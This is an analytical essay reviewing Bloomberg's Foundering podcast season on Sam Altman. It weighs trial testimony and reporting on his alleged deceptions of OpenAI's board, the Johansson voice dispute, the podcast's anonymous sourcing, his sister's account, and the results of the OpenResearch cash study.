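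Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever did not check her accounts with the other people involved, which seriously weakens the memo. When a lawyer asked why not, he said it hadn't occurred to him. Sutskever also wrote that YC had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who was passing on a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another executive, so the memo is not reliable evidence in the dispute over Altman's exit from YC. Sutskever said he has since learned how important first-hand knowledge is.

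In Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026), Murati says under oath that Altman told one person one thing and another the opposite, and was at times deceptive with her. But she also says that she wanted him to stay as chief executive and pressed the board for a fuller justification. Sutskever testified that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". These accounts are hard to reconcile, though Murati could have discussed removing Altman and still been appalled by how it happened. In Hagey's version, as Mowshowitz summarizes it, the directors stayed quiet largely to protect Murati as their source, and did not even tell her why they had fired Altman, although she had supplied much of their case and they were counting on her support.

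### The disputed approvals

Several accusations involve the Deployment Safety Board, a joint OpenAI and Microsoft group that reviewed risky models before release. Hagey reported that Altman told directors this group had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, and that Toner found it had approved only one. Microsoft also tested GPT-4 in India without the group's approval, and Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors.

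The best-documented case involves GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023. Altman told Murati that the legal department had said the model didn't need a safety review. She checked with Jason Kwon, OpenAI's top lawyer, whose account did not match Altman's. Asked under oath whether Altman had told the truth, Murati answered "No", according to AI Directory's *Mira Murati says Sam Altman misled OpenAI safety review*.

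It is less clear whether the model went through review. Murati says she made sure it did. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman — Day 7* reports from Toner's testimony that OpenAI released the model without review. Sutskever had included the matter in his memo, but said in his deposition that he did not know whether the model was reviewed. The accusation of lying is about what Kwon had told Altman, so it depends on whether Murati and Kwon understood Altman correctly, not on whether the review took place.

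Hagey named the people involved in the attempt to remove Toner. Altman allegedly told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner to go, when McCauley had said no such thing. This supports the episode's anonymous source, but some of the opposition to Toner was real, even if Altman invented McCauley's. Sutskever said in his deposition that he thought Toner's paper was close to "obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director, and that he had discussed her removal with Altman and at one point supported it. Altman also had an ordinary business reason to object to the paper, since the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI at the time.

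The episode also leaves out a proposal, the weekend after the firing, for OpenAI to merge with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea and remembers Toner as the director most supportive of it. The talks ended quickly over practical obstacles. Sutskever also recalls executives telling the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and Toner replying, in effect, that this could be consistent with the mission. That is a defensible reading of a charity's duties, but it would have alarmed anyone who worked there.

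Sutskever has said he reversed himself to try to save the company (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). He also had money at stake, with $4 billion in vested shares when the board fired Altman, according to *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath, 2026). Sutskever testified that he was not worried about losing his equity. His stake has since grown to about $7 billion, which gives him a reason to protect OpenAI and makes his testimony against its chief executive more credible.

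For their 2026 *New Yorker* investigation, Farrow and Marantz drew on memos by Dario Amodei as well as Sutskever, and called the collected material "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", as Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) reports. Amodei and Sutskever both now run competitors of OpenAI, but they wrote the memos criticizing Altman before they left the company.

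Altman told the court that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, he said that there were misunderstandings, that he was not trying to deceive the board and that he did not know about some of the specific accusations. A misunderstanding could explain any one of these incidents, but it explains less well why Murati, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever all complained. Sutskever's complaints, however, depended heavily on Murati's. The verdict in Musk's lawsuit did not settle who was telling the truth.

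### Is Altman "slippery"?

Huet concludes that Altman is slippery with words, and that when he says something "you cannot be sure that he actually means it". This could mean that he is inconsistent, because his later conduct doesn't match what he said, or that he is insincere, because he didn't believe it when he said it. Both are reasons for caution, but only insincerity is deceit. Huet's public examples mostly show inconsistency. The testimony about Kwon and McCauley is better evidence of deceit, because Altman couldn't alter what other people had said by changing his mind.

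Huet's main example is Altman's promise that the board could fire him, which he emphasized for years. At a staff meeting in 2019, Altman asked Hoffman on stage what he would do if Altman was failing at the job, and kept asking until Hoffman said he would fire him. In 2023, Altman told a Bloomberg conference that the board's power to fire him was important. After the board used that power, he said at Davos that a body with it "has got to have some accountability too". That condition is sensible, but he had not mentioned it when he was using the promise to reassure people.

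Altman's return does not prove that the promise was insincere, because the board did fire him and he never said he would refuse to return if it changed its mind. The alleged campaign against Toner is more damaging. If the directors are right, Altman publicly praised the board's power over him and, months later, used a false statement to try to remove one of its members.

Altman also told a Bloomberg audience in 2023 that people deserved basically as much time to ask questions as they wanted. Huet contrasts this with how Altman treats questions he dislikes. When Emily Chang asked him about his feud with Musk, he told her most other people asked about the technology. At Davos, when Stone asked Makanju about the five days, Altman cut in to ask whether they really wanted to spend their time on "the soap opera". Huet says he blocked the question. He did discourage it, but he also said Makanju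 could answer if she wanted to, and she began to.

Altman's irritability about gossip in an interview doesn't necessarily mean he went back on a promise of transparency. When the podcaster Lex Fridman asked where Sutskever was, Altman left it to Sutskever to say, which may have been ordinary discretion. OpenAI's decision to keep the law firm's findings private is better support for Huet's argument, because the findings concern how Altman ran a company that he had said deserved great scrutiny.

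Altman says he has no equity in OpenAI, which is true of direct ownership. Huet thinks he is partly sincere, because he is already rich, but notes that he can still want power, fame and influence. When Chang suggested to him in 2023 that he would not benefit financially if OpenAI became massively profitable, he replied that he had enough money, which did not answer the question. In May 2026 he confirmed in court that he has an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). The size of his share is unclear, but he stands to gain if OpenAI's value rises.

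Altman has had other financial connections to the company. Hagey reported that he did not tell the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies. He said the arrangement was temporary and for tax reasons, and OpenAI moved the fund out of his name in 2024. Shivon Zilis, who sat on the board until 2023, testified about a proposed deal for OpenAI to buy energy from Helion, in which Altman and Brockman had invested. They disclosed their interests and did not vote, but Zilis thought the deal was "super out of left field". Zilis works for Musk and has four children with him, so she is not a neutral witness. Still, a chief executive without shares can profit from what his company buys, so "no equity" was accurate but gave listeners too simple a picture of Altman's interests.

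The actress Scarlett Johansson's complaint, as the episode tells it, is the weakest of Huet's examples. Johansson said that Altman asked her in 2023 to voice ChatGPT, that she refused, and that OpenAI then released a voice so like hers that it fooled people close to her. Listeners could easily conclude that OpenAI looked for an imitator after she refused.

The Washington Post had reported otherwise on 22 May 2024, five weeks before the episode came out. Citing documents, recordings and interviews, it said OpenAI hired the actress behind the Sky voice in June 2023, months before Altman approached Johansson. The casting call did not ask for someone who sounded like Johansson. The actress's agent said OpenAI never mentioned Johansson or *Her*, the 2013 film in which she voices an AI assistant, and the actress's natural voice sounded identical to Sky.

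Altman encouraged the comparison. By Johansson's account, he asked her to reconsider two days before OpenAI demonstrated its new voice features in May 2024. On the day of the demonstration, he posted one word, "her". OpenAI withdrew Sky after Johansson's lawyers wrote to the company, and Altman said the voice was never intended to resemble hers. The hiring dates support his account of how OpenAI chose the actress, but his post makes it hard to believe he didn't want people to think of the film.

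## Sourcing, the Annie Altman episode and reception

Much of the series reuses public material, such as the statement in which Johansson made her complaint. As Huet told Zitron, it also has lots of new information, including interviews with people who worked with Altman or knew him when he was younger. But apart from his sister's story, most of the new accusations in the last four episodes come from people Huet does not name.

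### Who speaks

Seven people from outside Bloomberg give interviews in those episodes. Abbeel describes OpenAI's first months, when about twenty researchers worked in Brockman's apartment, on a couch, at the kitchen counter and on a bed. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist and former research director at an AI institute, explains how AI went from narrow systems to general ones and admits that he did not foresee this. Hoffman talks about money and the board, House about his novella, and Yuan and Bender about the fear of AI. Annie Altman, the youngest of the four Altman siblings, tells the story that takes up most of *OpenAI Part 4* (Huet, 2024). She is the only interviewee who criticizes Sam Altman's conduct from her own experience. Abbeel remembers him as sharp and very efficient with his time, and Hoffman sides with him against the board.

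Three Bloomberg journalists, Metz, Ghaffary and Vance, supply much of the rest. They are good witnesses to what reporters saw. Ghaffary, for example, waited outside OpenAI's offices on the Sunday after the firing to see whether Altman would come out. But they also guess, as when Vance says in Huet's second episode that the turmoil at OpenAI "must have been quite drastic" for Musk not to get his way. Vance is inferring this from how Musk usually behaves, not reporting what happened at the company.

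Most of the other voices come from archive tape. Toner's clips are from the TED AI Show, Sutskever's from a TED talk and the documentary *iHuman*, Musk's from CNBC, and Amodei's from two podcasts. Huet also uses other outlets' reporting, with credit, including the Wall Street Journal's account of Brockman's wife, Anna, tearfully pleading with Sutskever in OpenAI's lobby to change his mind.

Altman apparently gave no interview for the podcast. In the last four episodes, Huet presents none of his clips as recorded for the series, and those with an identified source come from conferences, podcasts, television and testimony to Congress. When Jamali asked what Altman had said about the reporting on his sister, Huet answered that Altman's mother had given a statement for the family. OpenAI's spokesperson responded on a couple of other points.

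| Claim | What it rests on | Reply in the episode |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI planned early on to share less of its science | An email from Sutskever | OpenAI said its mission was the same but its tactics had to change |
| Graham flew in to ask Altman to leave YC | One unnamed source | None |
| Altman's public view of AI risk softened | His 2015 blog post and recordings | None |
| Altman talks out of both sides of his mouth | Private complaints from an unstated number of people | None |
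| Altman offered his sister help with conditions attached | Her interview and an email from him | A statement from their mother |
| Altman misquoted a director to get Toner removed | An unnamed source, and Toner's own accusation of lying | OpenAI said his recollection differs significantly |
| Altman wants to be "world emperor" | One unnamed person who knows him | None |

Huet may have asked about the claims marked "None", since OpenAI left a list of questions about the final episode unanswered. Listeners cannot know which accusations Altman had a chance to answer.

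### Recordings and unnamed sources

Recordings are good evidence of how Altman's public statements changed, because anyone can check them. Huet told Jamali that the team listened to a lot of old interviews to trace those changes, which was possible because Altman had been in the public eye for almost two decades. It doesn't take an inside source to show that he praised the board's power to fire him and later complained that it lacked accountability.

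Huet interprets Altman's tone freely, but listeners can also hear the clips and judge it for themselves. In Munich he sounds "pretty arrogant" to Huet, and in the press conference after the law firm's investigation his apology to Toner sounds "mumbly and begrudging". However, Huet chose the clips from a very large supply, and editing can change the impression they give. The recap at the start of episode four runs Altman's line about abundance straight into his 2015 remark that AI will most likely end the world. Without dates, they sound like a single train of thought, although Huet had used these two ideas in the previous episode to show that what he said about AI had changed.

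Huet could learn little about Altman's private behavior from tape of public events, so she needed people who had dealt with him. Many did not want to be named. In a clip from the TED AI Show that Huet plays in the finale, Toner says that people are scared to go against Altman because they have seen him retaliate against critics, or because he has retaliated against them. Huet told Zitron that people she spoke to privately for the series generally found Altman impressive, but that some had complaints they thought too risky to make publicly.

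This is a good reason to protect sources, though Toner gives no example of retaliation in the clip. Altman's money and contacts might also keep people in the industry quiet even if he had never punished anyone. Because the sources are anonymous, listeners cannot tell whether the complaints in different episodes come from several people or just one, or whether the speaker once lost a job or an argument to Altman. Huet could have said more about these sources' connections to him without naming them.

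Naming a source doesn't always make an accusation much easier to check. Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI employee, posted during the firing that Altman had always been nice to him but had lied to him on various occasions. Huet asked Irving to clarify and got no response. Because Irving is named, listeners know that he worked at OpenAI, but they have no specific incident to examine.

It matters more whether an unnamed source describes an event or gives an opinion. Sutskever's later testimony and Hagey's reporting could support the account of Altman misquoting a director, because that account concerned something he either said or did not say. The remark that Altman wants to be "world emperor" is one person's view of his ambitions, and listeners cannot know whether the speaker is a friend, a rival or someone making a joke. The quotation would not meet the Associated Press's rule that reporters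 use unnamed sources for information and not for opinion or speculation.

Huet nevertheless puts the phrase "world emperor" in the closing lines of the series, just before Graham's remark that Altman's goal is "to make the whole future". Graham said this to *The New Yorker* in 2016 about a protégé he admired, but it sounds like a warning when it follows "world emperor".

### Altman's sister and unconditional cash

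Episode four relies on a named source but is the hardest part of the series to assess. Altman has supported a universal basic income, paid to everyone without conditions, since at least 2016. He expects AI to put many people out of work, and told the podcaster Joe Rogan that the change would be good overall but that people would lose things along the way. He also promises an end to poverty, and in Huet's third episode he predicts that within fifty years healthcare, enough food and a place to live will be basic human rights.

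Annie Altman had by then spent years struggling to keep a stable home in Hawaii. She told Huet that she ran out of money after her father died in 2018, and that her family refused when she asked for help with rent and groceries. The family gave her money at times, but she says it always came with heavy conditions. She forwarded Huet an email in which Sam Altman offered to cover her rent and other costs if she shared her bank statements and gave him and their mother a say in other private matters. In 2022 he offered to buy her a house. She turned it down because it would not have been in her name, and she saw the offer as another attempt to control her.

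Huet checked parts of this account by reading emails and other documents, driving to many of the places Annie had lived, and meeting people who had lived with her. These checks can confirm that Annie moved often and that Altman asked for conditions, but not what the two said on the phone or why the family refused her. Annie remembers Altman responding coldly in 2022 when she told him how she was supporting herself, while a person close to him told Huet that Altman remembers the conversation differently. Huet also admits that she sometimes doubted unrelated things Annie said. Huet deserves credit for including this in the episode, but listeners can't tell how much it should worry them without knowing what those things were.

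Their mother, Connie Gibstine, replied that the family loved Annie and had offered her financial help over the years, and was still offering it. She said it was extraordinarily difficult to support Annie without making things worse. In her statement, Gibstine disputed the idea that the family had abandoned Annie but did not deny that the help had conditions.

Annie reads aloud an email that Altman sent her in September 2023, just before Yom Kippur, the Jewish day of atonement, asking for forgiveness. He wrote that he had wanted their mother to lead the decisions and had thought it better for everyone if Annie could support herself, but he conceded, "I made the wrong call and should have just kept supporting you."

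The next day, *New York* magazine published Elizabeth Weil's profile of Altman, which introduced many readers to his sister. The magazine had already contacted him to check facts, so Annie found the timing telling. The email does look like damage control, but people also traditionally ask for forgiveness before Yom Kippur, and he may have had both reasons. It is the best evidence in the episode because it comes from him. Altman writes that he should have "kept sending" money without conditions, which suggests that he had once done so. Annie says there were always conditions, and Huet does not pursue the discrepancy.

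In 2025 Annie Altman sued her brother over alleged childhood abuse, which he and the rest of the family deny. A federal judge dismissed the case in October 2026 without deciding whether the allegation was true, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Sam Altman’s sister’s sexual abuse lawsuit* (2026).

### What a family dispute can show

Huet argues that Altman's promise to protect everyone sounds hollow given his sister's life. He says publicly that people should get money without conditions, but when she needed help, it was "not so simple". The finale lists this among the times his actions did not match his words.

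The dispute is not evidence about whether a basic income works, because the effect of regular cash on poverty doesn't depend on how the policy's supporters treat their relatives.

The story is stronger as evidence about Altman's sincerity, though he has a reasonable defence. A government knows little about each citizen, and checking how people live is expensive and intrusive, so it may do best to pay everybody unconditionally. A brother knows the person and may have particular worries, so he could want the state to give unconditional cash and still be careful about giving it to a relative.

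But people also support a basic income because they think that recipients usually know best what they need, and that anyone who sets conditions gains power over them. That reasoning applies to families too, and it is close to Annie's complaint. Altman says in his email that he was wrong, and he doesn't defend the conditions as the right approach within a family. The episode therefore gives fairly good evidence that he found unconditional giving hard when he was the one giving. This common inconsistency does not show that he never believed in the policy.

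Huet has a better argument about power. If AI replaces most paid work and people live on monthly checks from an income system run by Altman, his willingness to attach conditions would be a problem for everyone. But this argument depends on whether he would run the system. His 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything* proposed that the American government tax large companies and private land and pay the proceeds to every adult citizen, which would give Altman no control over the payments.

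Some of Altman's other ideas fit Huet's fear better. He co-founded Worldcoin, which scans people's eyes with a silver orb, registers each person as a unique human and gives them digital currency. One aim was to use this registry to pay everyone a basic income. In May 2024, a month before the episode, he suggested on the *All-In* podcast that everyone might one day get a share of the computing power of a future GPT model instead of cash. People would then depend on OpenAI or a similar company for their income, which is what Huet fears.

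Huet could have made the argument with little more than Altman's two emails, but she spends much of two episodes on Annie's private life. She told Jamali that the team thought a lot about how much to include, and wanted listeners to hear from Annie directly. Annie chose to speak, and she feared that reporters would dismiss her because Altman never mentioned her in public, so leaving her out would not have been neutral. But many of the painful details make listeners feel sorry for her without adding anything about Altman or his policies.

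### The income study

Altman's study of unconditional cash is much better evidence about the policy, but Huet gives it only a few sentences. According to the episode, Altman started a study in Oakland in 2016 that eventually gave 1,000 people $1,000 a month. Huet told Zitron that the payments went to families in Oakland, but YC ran only a small pilot there, and the main study took place in Texas and Illinois.

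OpenResearch, a nonprofit that grew out of YC's research arm, ran the main study with funding from OpenAI, Altman and others. It recruited 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 with low incomes and randomly chose 1,000 of them to receive $1,000 a month for three years. The other 2,000 received $50 a month as a comparison group. The money came without conditions, but it was not universal, because most people around the recipients got nothing. The study therefore could not show what would happen to prices, wages or taxes if everyone were paid.

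The payments ended in 2023. Huet told Jamali in July 2024 that the study was still ongoing, and the researchers published their first results later that month. People who received $1,000 worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week than the comparison group and were two percentage points less likely to have a job. Excluding the payments, their incomes were about $1,500 a year lower. They spent about $310 a month more, mostly on food, rent and transport. Their stress and mental health improved in the first year, but this had faded by the second, and the researchers found no clear effect on physical health.

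Few recipients stopped working, so the results don't support the fear that free money makes people idle. They also give little support to Altman's talk of ending poverty, since the payments helped with everyday costs but did not lead to better-paid work. Annie says having a deposit in the bank would have kept her out of some bad living arrangements. Recipients' extra spending on rent is consistent with that, although an average across 1,000 people cannot show what the money would have done for her.

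### Reception

Coverage of this season seems to have been mostly interviews with Huet, and independent reviews are hard to find. Bloomberg promoted it on its own daily podcast, *Big Take*, the day before the first episodes came out. According to the description of that 43-minute conversation, *New Details About Sam Altman's Past and What They Mean for OpenAI* (Gura, 2024), Huet had spent months talking to people who know Altman, including his mentors and some of the world's biggest investors.

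Marketplace, a public radio programme about business, ran Jamali's interview with Huet on 9 July, after the season had ended. Jamali played a clip of Annie and asked what Altman had said in reply, but mostly let Huet explain the series and did not press for details about its sources. Huet described Altman as a skilful talker who can take over a conversation so quickly that listeners might miss it.

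Zitron's podcast, *Better Offline*, was livelier, because Zitron thought much less of Altman than Huet did. In his monologues around the interview, he called Altman a "manipulative con artist" and said that AI was a bubble. Huet instead defended Altman's intelligence and said that OpenAI had obviously been a commercial success so far and that his skill with people was useful for building a very big company. When Zitron complained about the gap between Altman's promises and what ChatGPT could do, Huet replied that chief executives often have to sell a vision of the future. Huet placed Altman somewhere between those who expect AI to cause disaster and those who want to build it as fast as possible.

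Huet's more cautious judgement has held up better. Zitron told listeners that ChatGPT's growth had effectively stopped at 100 million users, but by October 2025 OpenAI was reporting 800 million weekly users.

Bloomberg's page for *Foundering* calls the podcast "award-winning", but it names no award and describes all five seasons, so it is not evidence that the OpenAI season won anything. It is also unclear how much the season influenced later work on Altman. Hagey's biography and the *New Yorker* investigation also examine whether people can trust him, but the board had already made that an obvious question by firing him.
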